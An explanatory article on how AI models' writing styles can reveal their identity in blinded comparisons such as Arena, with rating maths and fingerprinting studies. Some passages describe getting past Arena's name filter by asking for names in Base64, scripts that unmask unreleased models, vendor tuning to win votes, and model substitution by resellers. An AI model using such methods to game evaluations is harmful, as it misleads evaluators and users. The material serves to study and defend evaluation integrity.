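# Stylistic leakage in blinded comparisons of AI models

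## How blinded comparisons of AI models work

In a blinded comparison of AI models, the organizers try to keep the people who judge or attack the models from knowing which model they are dealing with. The models are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though companies also compare image and video generators this way. Typically a judge sees two answers to the same question, with no names attached, and picks the better one. The organizers then combine many such choices into a ranking.

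Researchers adopted blinded comparisons because many chatbot requests have no single correct answer. A program can mark an arithmetic test, but not a wedding speech or advice on a quarrel with a landlord. A person has to choose the answer they prefer, and knowing that one came from a famous company may influence their choice.

The best-known blinded comparison of AI models is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was a side project of Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, two doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked with the computer science professor Ion Stoica. It launched as a company in April 2025, according to *LMArena*, a profile of the business (Zhang, 2025). The company used the name LMArena for a time before shortening it to Arena. Other organizations have built their own arenas, and "arena" in lower case now refers to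 any public platform where users compare answers from unnamed models and vote.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, which can be any question or instruction, and the site sends it to two models. According to Arena's policy statement, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model typically has the same chance of selection, with some adjustments. At least one model in each battle must be publicly available, but the other may be one that has not yet been released.

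The two answers then appear without names. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. Once the visitor votes, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt. Only votes cast before the reveal affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them side by side, but Arena keeps those votes out of the leaderboard.

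Unreleased models appear under codenames. A developer can enter several versions of a model, subject to the platform's capacity, and Arena privately reports the results to the developer once each version has enough votes, at least 1,000. The developer can then decide which version to release. Public models also need at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists them.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting the votes from these battles in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. The second is more surprising, because voters could not see the new models'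 names. Some voters may have recognized a familiar style. Alternatively, a model may continue more smoothly from text that a related model wrote, in which case voters were responding to a better answer. The correction works the same way under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things two at a time. The model assigns each competitor a single positive number, its strength. If model A has strength s_A and model B has strength s_B, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is A's share of their combined strength:

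P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three battles in four.

A computer estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that would have made the actual votes most probable, a calculation called logistic regression. Because it uses all the votes at once, it can rank two models that have never been compared directly from their results against shared opponents. For example, if A wins 60% of its battles against C and B wins 55% of its own against C, the formula predicts that A would beat B about 55% of the time.

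For publication, Arena puts the results on a scale that resembles chess ratings. It takes the logarithm of each strength, multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it describes as cosmetic. With the base of 10 that is usual in chess, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change them.

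On November 22, 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text, with a rating of 1,527, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth, with 1,507. That 20-point gap gives the Google model a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)), or 53%, of winning a battle between them. With a 7-point lead over the second-place model, it should win 51 battles in 100. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind, should win about 45 of every 100 battles against the leader.

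Arena therefore needs a great many votes to measure the quite small differences at the top of its table. The formula also doesn't account for voters' reasons, so a vote for the more accurate answer and a vote for a favorite company each count as one win. Statisticians can add terms only for influences they have identified, as Arena did for its left-hand bias and does for features of style such as length.

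### What rides on the ranking

By that date in November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. The whole platform had collected about 3.5 million votes in September 2025, by Zhang's count. Arena also ranks models on images, video, web development and search, among other things.

The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says Arena influences funding, launches and publicity. The rankings also reach people who don't vote. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) reproduced the table for readers of the bank's weekly AI briefing.

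In September 2025, Arena began selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on its users' judgments. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue at $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of its customers are the companies it ranks, according to the TechCrunch headline.

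An episode from April 2025 suggests how much developers value a good rating. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which it had customized to appeal to human voters. After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles. It said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena also added the publicly downloadable version to the site and changed its policies. Meta had to work out what voters like, but nobody had to uncover a model's name for any of this to happen.

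### Other comparisons that hide names

Anyone who visits Arena can vote. To test whether a model can draft a contract or a treatment plan, organizers need lawyers or doctors as judges. They may ask these experts to compare finished documents without telling them who or what produced each one. Sometimes a human professional wrote one of the documents.

In NVIDIA's specialized arena, annotators watch a driving clip, read a question about it and compare answers labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". They can strongly prefer one answer, somewhat prefer it, call a tie, reject both or skip the match. NVIDIA starts every model at a rating of 1,500 and updates the ratings after each vote with a system called Glicko-2, whereas Arena calculates its ratings from all its votes together.

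Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads the answers and returns a score or a preference. Arena ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and since October 2026 it has used an AI judge to decide which of an agent's command-line operations count as failures. Developers can easily leave model names out of what the judge reads, but it is harder to keep the judge independent of the models being compared, since it may be one of them or closely related to one.

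Red-team competitions hide the models' names from attackers. Participants try to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a crime or tricking an agent into leaking private data. The organizers often give the models false names and report each one's attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Participants may never compare two answers, but knowing a model's name could still affect their effort. An attacker who knows that a model has a reputation for toughness might give up on it early, or might try harder for the prestige of breaking it. Either way, the success rate would partly reflect the reputation.

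### Hiding a name and blinding a judge

The word "blinding" comes from medicine. In a drug trial, some patients receive the drug and others receive a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Patients who know they are taking the drug may report feeling better because they expect to. Doctors who know which patients are taking it may look harder for signs of improvement in them. So in a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug. The pills look alike, and the bottles are labeled with a code instead of a name.

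The code does not always hide the treatment. Older antidepressants cause a dry mouth, so a patient who notices one can guess which treatment they are taking. Some researchers responded by giving the comparison group a pill that also dries the mouth but has no known effect on depression. Others ask patients at the end of a trial to guess which treatment they had, to check whether the blinding worked.

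To anonymize AI models, the organizer of a comparison removes or replaces their names. The comparison is blinded only if the evaluator doesn't know which model wrote each answer, and anonymization doesn't guarantee that. The simplest way for an evaluator to identify a model is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and several universities in collaboration with Arena's developers, asked seven models "Who are you?" 1,000 times each. Each model gave its own name or its maker's in more than 90% of its replies. To counter this, Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name.

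Arena has also tried to remove less obvious clues. Search tools cite web pages in different ways, so Arena standardized and randomized the citation format when it compared them, as Zhang describes. In a comparison of coding assistants, it showed both suggestions at the same time so that the faster model would not gain an advantage by appearing first. Neither measure changes the wording of an answer, which voters must read to judge it.

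## What stylistic leakage is and how it could bias a result

Stylistic leakage is information about a model's identity that an evaluator picks up from the style of its answers. Style includes length, headings and bullet points, word choice, tone, and how an answer opens and closes. For example, on a site that shows two answers with the models' names hidden, someone who uses Claude every day may notice a familiar turn of phrase in one answer and conclude that Claude wrote it.

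Leakage is a matter of degree, and a combination of habits can make a model recognizable even if none of them is unusual alone. Suppose a site draws at random from 50 models, so each has a 2% chance of having written a given answer. One of them, model A, ends 60% of its answers with an offer of further help, while the other models do so 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, A writes 20, and 12 of those end with the offer. The other models write 980, and 98 of those end with it. An answer with the offer therefore has a 12 in 110 chance of coming from A, or about 11%, which is more than five times the original 2% but still a poor basis for a guess. If A had a second habit with the same frequencies, independent of the first, an answer showing both would have a 42% chance of being A's. With a third such habit, the chance would be 82%.

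### When a model states its own name

A model that answers "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" also reveals its identity, but through the answer's content rather than its style. Arena's filter is meant to catch such answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that used a keyword search for model names such as GPT and company names such as OpenAI.

Models often name themselves when voters ask, so the filter has many answers to catch. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, "Who are you?" got models to identify themselves at rates from 91.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2 to 100% for Google's Gemma 2. Other wordings worked less consistently. "How should I refer to you as an AI?" always got a name from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models tended to give only a family name, such as Llama, without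 the version, which is enough for a voter who wants to favor Meta but doesn't distinguish one Llama from another. Voters could also get around the filter with a method described in the study, asking for the name in Base64, which encodes text as strings that a keyword search would miss.

Researchers have used the same question to find out who was testing unreleased models on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The researchers relied on Arena's filter to discard these votes so that they would not affect the rankings.

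The replies linked 64 private models to 10 providers. Meta alone had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 14 models, with codenames such as "kiwi" and "pegasus", remained unidentified. One called "raspberry" usually gave no name but named Amazon in three replies. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models. These were routers, which pass each prompt to another model, so the replies may have correctly named the maker of the model that wrote them.

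A model's statement about its identity can also be false. *STEMMA* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models misstate their identity, and when models claimed a false maker, they mostly named a well-known one such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A voter who believed such a reply would favor or punish the wrong company.

In January 2026, Arena began applying its identity filter more consistently, along with other checks on its data. The rankings barely changed, so the votes the filter had previously missed were probably not distorting them much. But a keyword filter searches for names, so it can't detect when a voter recognizes a model by its style alone.

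### Liking a style and liking a better answer

A voter can prefer long, neatly formatted answers without knowing which model wrote them. This style preference is common enough that Arena measures the length of each answer and counts its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Meta's customized Llama 4 entry appealed to it. Style preference may well distort a ranking, but better blinding would not help, because the preference doesn't depend on recognizing the model.

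Real differences in quality can also look like leakage. People use good models more, so they get to know how those models write. Voters may then recognize the better models and vote for them more often, even if recognition doesn't change any votes. Style is also part of the quality of many answers. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a gentle tone may be most of what someone wants from advice about a bereavement.

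An experiment can separate these cases by keeping the answer the same and changing what the voter believes about its maker. If the vote changes, the cause is identity bias. Otherwise, the voter is responding to the answer's style or substance.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges favored their own answers slightly less when they could see the names, and concluded that the judges were mostly responding to features such as style. This test does not rule out self-recognition, because if a judge had already recognized its own writing, the names would add no information and its choices would not change much either. Labeling the answers with false names would distinguish between the two explanations.

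### Three hard cases

Suppose a voter asks for a mathematical proof that only one model on the site can produce, sees a correct proof in one of the answers, and guesses which model wrote it. This is not stylistic leakage, because the voter identified the model from the substance of its answer. It needn't bias the vote either, since the correct proof deserves to win. The vote would be biased if knowing which model wrote the answer led the voter to trust parts they can't check. Similarly, patients who recover in a drug trial may guess correctly that they had the real drug, so a high rate of correct guesses doesn't prove that side effects revealed the treatment.

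Another voter is certain that Claude wrote an answer and votes for it out of loyalty, but the answer came from Gemini. This is still identity bias, because the voter acted on a belief about the maker, even though it was false. If loyal voters make such mistakes at random, their votes scatter across many models and add noise. But if they regularly mistake one model for their favorite, that model gets votes meant for the favorite. Voters who are bad at identifying models can therefore still bias a ranking if their mistakes benefit some models more than others.

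Experimenters can use false beliefs to test for bias. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave language models true or false cues about which model they were, then compared, for example, how the models rated job candidates who preferred one AI model to another. Each model was the same under both cues, so any difference between its ratings had to come from the cue.

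The third case is a voter who likes a familiar style but can't name the model. If they just find the answer comfortable to read, this is style preference. If they think "this is the one I use at work", they have identified the model, even without its name. Arena votes don't record what voters believed, so someone would have to ask them to distinguish the two.

### The argument in four premises

For stylistic leakage to bias a blinded comparison, four things have to be true:

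1. Outputs carry identity.
2. Evaluators read it.
3. Evaluators who read it judge or act differently as a result.
4. The difference is large and one-sided enough to change the result.

A model's outputs contain at least some information about which model wrote them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* assumes that two different models never have exactly the same distribution of replies to a prompt, written as M(P) ≠ M′(P), where M and M′ are the models and P is the prompt. If you asked both models the same question thousands of times, you would get different mixtures of replies. This is almost certainly true, but a voter sees only one reply from each model, and the difference may not show there. The premise that a single reply can help identify its model would fail if a detector trained on many examples of each model's writing did no better than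 chance on single answers to ordinary prompts.

Trained detectors do much better than chance in published tests, so the premise holds for many models, but it may not hold for every pair. *InterPol* (2026) notes that statistical cues become unreliable when models write alike or rank close together. The signal may therefore be weakest between closely ranked models, where a small bias matters most.

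A program that identifies models by their style may be using cues that people don't notice. It can count every word in an answer, while a voter who asks about tax is reading to find out what they owe. Researchers can test whether voters recognize the models by asking them to name each one before the site reveals it. If they guess no better than chance, those voters aren't recognizing the models.

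Someone who answers "ChatGPT" every time will be right whenever a ChatGPT model appears, even without reading the responses, so the researchers have to compare voters' scores with what this kind of guessing would score. Asking voters to identify the model may also prompt them to look for clues they would otherwise ignore. A high score would then show that voters can identify models, but not that they do so when they vote.

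A voter can recognize a model and still vote for the better answer, so researchers need to test separately whether recognition changes judgment. The cleanest test is to show people the same answer under the model's real name, a false name or no name, chosen at random. If they like it equally well in each case, recognition is harmless. Comparing Arena voters who recognize a model with those who don't is less informative. Those who recognize it are likely to be its regular users, and they may have chosen it because it suits the questions they ask. In a red-team competition, researchers would instead look for changes in behavior, such as how long attackers persist with a model they believe is hard to break.

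The last premise is that the individual changes add up to a different overall result. Recognition could change thousands of votes without changing the ranking if the changes cancel out or are small compared with the gaps between models. An equal rating gain for every model would also have no effect on the ranking, because only the differences between ratings matter. In attack tests, an attacker who gives up early makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes, so the success rate changes only if the missing attempts would have succeeded more or less often than the others.

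Some researchers assume that blinding keeps a model's reputation from affecting votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. They conclude that people's standards rose. That conclusion relies on blinding, and they write that on Arena "a person cannot judge a model by its reputation."

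Leakage could also explain the rise if voters recognized the older models by their style and marked them down as out of date. The study's figures make this unlikely to be the main cause. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so recognition would have had to hurt both models about equally. The rise also appeared in 17 of the 18 unchanged models that voters judged most often, and voters probably could not recognize nearly all of them. They might still have noticed that an answer sounded like older AI in general, which is easier than identifying a model.

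### How a few loyal voters move a rating

If models A and B are equally good, each should win half of their battles. But if 30% of voters recognize A, and a fifth of those vote for it regardless of the answers, A gets 6% of all votes from them. The other 94% of voters split evenly and give A another 47%, so A wins 53% of the battles.

The rating formula turns this into points:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21

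On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, 20 points separated the first model from the fifth. A few changed votes can produce a gap of that size. Suppose two models are evenly matched, but 6 in every 100 voters are partisans of model A who recognize its style and vote for it. Half of them would have chosen A anyway, so recognition changes only 3 votes in every 100, which is enough to put A about 20 points ahead.

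More votes would not correct the error. After 1,000 battles between A and B, the margin of error on the win rate is about 3 percentage points, so a careful reader would not be sure that A was ahead. After 10,000 battles the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and A's false lead would look real. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but that filter may not catch these partisans. The site has hundreds of models, so most battles don't include A, and in those battles the partisans vote normally.

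Now suppose that another 6% of voters always vote for B, some perhaps because they recognize B and admire its maker, and others because they recognize A and dislike its maker. The remaining 88% split evenly, so each model gets 44% of the vote from them and 6% from the voters who always choose it. The models tie at 50%, and A's 21-point lead disappears, even though twice as many voters are now ignoring the answers. If only 4% always voted for B, A would win 51% of the vote and lead by 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

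A more general formula covers models that are not equally good:

A's win rate = (1 − a − b) × w + a

Here a is the share of voters who always choose A, b is the share who always choose B, and w is A's win rate among everyone else. Suppose A is much weaker than B and wins only 10% of the votes cast on merit. If 6% of voters always choose A and none always choose B, A's win rate rises to 15.4%, and its rating deficit shrinks from 382 points to 296. The same 6% adds 21 points to A's rating when the models are equal but 86 here, because A would otherwise have lost nearly all of those votes.

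Equal numbers of partisans on each side cancel out exactly only when the models are equally good. Otherwise, they make the better model's lead look smaller than it is, without changing which model comes first. If model A would win 60% of votes without partisans, and 6% of voters are partisans for each model, A wins 58.8% and its lead falls from 70 rating points to 62.

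## What makes a model's writing recognizable

Loyal voters can favor model A only if its answers differ from other models' in ways they notice. These differences range from punctuation to content, and together make up the model's signature.

### From punctuation to content

Models differ in how much they write. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) gave five models the same 2,250 briefs for company blog posts, and the models' average post lengths ranged from 1,064 to 1,541 words.

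Models also differ in tone and punctuation. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models, then prompted several leading models to name the writer of each text and explain their answers. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave similar accounts of the three biggest developers' models. In these accounts, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the "and" in a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humor, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and invents named sources for its news articles.

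The researchers kept only traits that came up significantly more often for one company's texts than for any other's, so the traits are not just complaints about AI prose in general. But a model that has already decided that Claude wrote a text may list traits it associates with Claude, whether or not those traits influenced its decision.

Users tend to notice repeated phrases first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context calls for. Their examples include favorite words such as "delve", routine praise for the question, generic reassurance and a closing offer of more help. They found few comparable measurements of the newest models, so lists of a current model's favorite phrases rest mostly on users' impressions.

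Grammar can be distinctive too. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares models by their sequences of parts of speech. Clipped sentence openings such as "Need third" help distinguish OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from eighteen other models.

Madler examined the structure of posts rather than their wording: which points a post makes, in what order, with what evidence and in whose voice. Using 176 such features, a program chose among the five models and a human author and correctly identified the source of 68.6% of posts. Random guessing would get 16.7%. The program recognized human posts almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the AI posts alone was nearer 63%. *StoryScope* (2026), which introduced the method, had reached 68.4% on fiction.

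How recognizable a model is depends on the kind of text. Claude was the easiest of the five models to recognize in the fiction study and the hardest in Madler's blog posts. On a site where people ask for anything from poems to tax advice, a model may therefore be easy to recognize in some battles but not in others.

### An experiment with five chatbots

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well each part of an answer identifies the model that wrote it. They put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 answers per model to train a classifier and the other 1,000 to test it.

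The classifier started from LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent a passage as a list of numbers. The researchers added a layer that converts those numbers into a score for each chatbot, then trained the system on the labeled answers. It read at most the first 512 tokens (words and word fragments) of each answer.

A classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that with only two chatbots to choose between, the classifier scored from 97.2% to 99.9%, while the researchers scored 60% to 70%. The classifier also reached 96.3% on four smaller models with downloadable weights (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral).

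To find where the information lay, the researchers removed parts of the answers and trained the classifier again on what was left.

| What the classifier could read | Accuracy on the five chatbots |
|---|---|
| The answer as written | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for all text | 73.1% |
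| The first token only | about 50% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

A classifier can recognize a model mostly by its word choice, since scrambling the order of the words lowers accuracy by only about six points. Formatting alone is enough to identify most answers, but removing it barely lowers accuracy because the words give the classifier much the same information. A site that displayed every answer as plain text would therefore remove an obvious clue but leave a trained detector nearly as accurate. The models also differ in more than their exact wording, since accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers.

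The models remained recognizable under other changes. Classifiers for the four smaller models still scored at least 88.3% when tested on a different collection of prompts from the one used in training. Asking those models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words affected its style so little that a classifier could hardly identify which setting had produced an answer.

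A much simpler program, which only weighed how often words and pairs of words appeared, identified which of the five chatbots had written a response with 85.5% accuracy. Its weights show which phrases distinguished them. ChatGPT's characteristic phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Claude's included "according to" and "based on", often in reference to the text in the question, and Claude used "the" and "and" less than the others did. ChatGPT often used headings and put the key points of its numbered lists in bold, while many of Claude's answers had neither. Gemini used more italics than the rest.

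The researchers showed a language model 35 pairs of unlabeled answers and asked it to describe the differences in tone and content. It described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and explanatory, and Claude's as brief and direct. The results were similar when Claude, Grok or Gemini made the comparison. In a comparison between Grok and Gemini, Grok's answers had richer language and fuller content, while Gemini's got to the point faster. DeepSeek was hardest to separate from ChatGPT, though the classifier still told them apart 97.2% of the time.

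The researchers collected these answers between November 2024 and February 2025, so the phrases describe models that their makers have since replaced. *StoryScope* notes that new versions often lose such surface habits. Voters and detectors therefore have to keep relearning a model's style, sometimes even when its name stays the same. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model in September 2026 with a version meant to repeat itself less, without changing the name.

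### Where the habits come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge collection of writing. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and produce answers that people like. Sun and colleagues tested versions of the four smaller models that had been through only the first stage, and the classifier still identified the source of 87.3% of their texts. Differences in data and training methods evidently make a model's writing recognizable even before it is trained to chat.

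The later training seems to make models' writing more distinctive. Accuracy in telling Llama from Qwen rose from 81.7% to 97.8%, and accuracy in telling all four models apart by formatting alone rose from 38.5% to 77.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the early versions continued passages from web pages while the finished ones answered questions. But the early versions mostly wrote plain text, so it makes sense that distinctive use of headings and bullet points came later.

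In much of that later training, people or programs score a model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the scores favor a certain phrase, the model will use it more. Wu and colleagues consider this a plausible source of overused words such as "delve", though the studies they review do not establish the mechanism.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", to a reward used in training. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It was most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problems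 that didn't.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's answers also ended up as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model also mentioned goblins.

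OpenAI's stopgap was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that in its coding app, Codex, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. One model can thus have different habits in different products, and someone who knows it from a company's app may not recognize it on a comparison site that uses another system prompt.

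### Borrowed signatures and family resemblance

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the trained model picks up the other's writing habits. Sun and colleagues trained early versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

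Something similar may have happened to several current models. Desai and colleagues found that their three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The same detectors attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

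A detector may also answer "Claude" because it can't recognize the newer model that wrote the text. Desai and colleagues think this happened with most of the open models' texts that were attributed to Claude, because the detectors cited few traits specific to Claude. But in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted the dry wit they associated with Claude, and they found Claude's traits far less often in earlier models from the same two companies. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is good evidence that the two models' writing resembles Claude's, but style alone can't show what caused the resemblance.

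The resemblance can affect a blinded comparison whatever its cause. If voters mistake Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, as these detectors do, people loyal to Claude will give some of their votes to Kimi K3.

Models from one family are also hard to separate. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The detectors in Desai and colleagues' study could usually recognize the three biggest companies but rarely identified the exact model, though a voter who favors a company only needs to recognize the company.

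Nearly all models share some habits. In Madler's study, the typical AI blog post stated its thesis and outlined its structure before the first section, contrasted a modern approach with an outdated one, and ended by repeating the thesis. Human posts varied much more. Madler found 28 structural features that pointed mainly to one source, of which 17 pointed to human authors and none to Claude. A reader who is very good at spotting AI writing can therefore still have little idea which model wrote it.

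### When one model continues another's conversation

When Arena creates a battle from an ordinary chat, two new models continue a conversation that another model began. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model in this position starts to write like the model it replaced.

Tian was studying resellers that might sell access to an expensive model and quietly switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. In the experiment, one model wrote the first four answers and a substitute wrote the fifth. Tian fixed the user's messages in advance, so they didn't depend on the answers. A classifier much like Sun and colleagues' then tested whether the fifth answer looked like the original model's work. Tian set it so that it would wrongly reject about 5% of the original model's answers.

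| Original model and substitute | Substitute detected in its own conversation | Substitute detected after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, then Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, then MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
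| GPT-6.1 Sol, then MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% |

The size of the effect depends on the models and on the detector. The main classifier still detected DeepSeek easily after it took over from GPT-6.1 Sol, but the detection rate of a simpler classifier based on word and character counts fell from 83% to 43% on the same pair. Training the main classifier on examples of such handoffs raised its detection of DeepSeek after a handoff from Sonnet from 72% to 83%. The training did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was missing from the training data.

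Tian changed the earlier answers and had the substitutes reply again to find out what they were picking up. Much of the resemblance disappeared when another model restated those answers in its own words. When a third model restated them in its own style, the substitute's reply became more like that model's writing. The content was meant to stay the same, so the style of the conversation must have caused at least part of the change. Formatting accounted for 63% of the effect when both models came from the same company and 23% when the substitute was one of the open models. Copying does not explain the resemblance, since DeepSeek repeated very little of the earlier wording and hiding the repeated passages made no difference.

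The effect was still present six turns after the switch. It was smaller for some pairs of open models when Tian used messages from real users instead of simulated ones, so its size may differ on a public site.

In Arena's mid-chat battles, both answers may therefore carry traces of an earlier model that isn't competing. Voters would find it harder to recognize either competitor, and someone who thought they recognized Claude might be noticing the style of the earlier answers. Arena also found that models had an advantage when they came from the same organization as the earlier model. Tian's finding that Haiku was harder to detect after Sonnet than DeepSeek was fits the idea that a related model continues more smoothly. But Tian didn't ask anyone which answers they preferred, so the advantage could also come from voters recognizing a familiar style.

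In ordinary battles with follow-up questions, by contrast, a model that sees only its own earlier answers has no other model's style to imitate, and each turn gives the voter more of its writing to identify it by.

Tests that use prepared conversations should give every model the same one and compare each reply with others written from the same starting point. Tian built a detection method on this principle. It asks the original model to answer the same message four times, then ranks the answer being checked among those four by how closely each resembles the original model's usual writing. A genuine answer will rank last of the five a fifth of the time by chance, so the method combines ranks from several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations.

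### The working habits of coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and its choices can identify the model behind it. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In one of these versions, the first test run failed because of a temporary fault. In another, a test contradicted the instructions. The researchers recorded choices such as whether the agent looked for the cause of a failure or just tried again, and whether it checked its work after the last edit.

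From six such runs, their program identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results). On one simple repair, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 wrote explanations between steps, looked at related code and ran the tests. In a smaller trial with six models, changing the agent's final written reply did not affect accuracy.

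These results come from favorable conditions. The researchers chose tasks that would bring out differences and collected examples of each model in each harness beforehand. When they added models for which the program had no examples, it correctly identified 71% to 76% of the runs from known models and misattributed 12% to 15% of the runs from new models to a known one. A person watching an agent do one job of their own would have far less evidence.

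The harness changes how an agent works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) identified older agents from their sequences of actions with 85.7% accuracy, but some of them used different harnesses as well as different models, which made them easier to tell apart. On a scale where 0 means identical behavior and 1 means no overlap, the same model in two harnesses differed by 0.53, about as much as different generations of one model family. A model trained on Claude 3.7's work differed from Claude by only 0.25, so distillation seems to pass on working habits as well as style.

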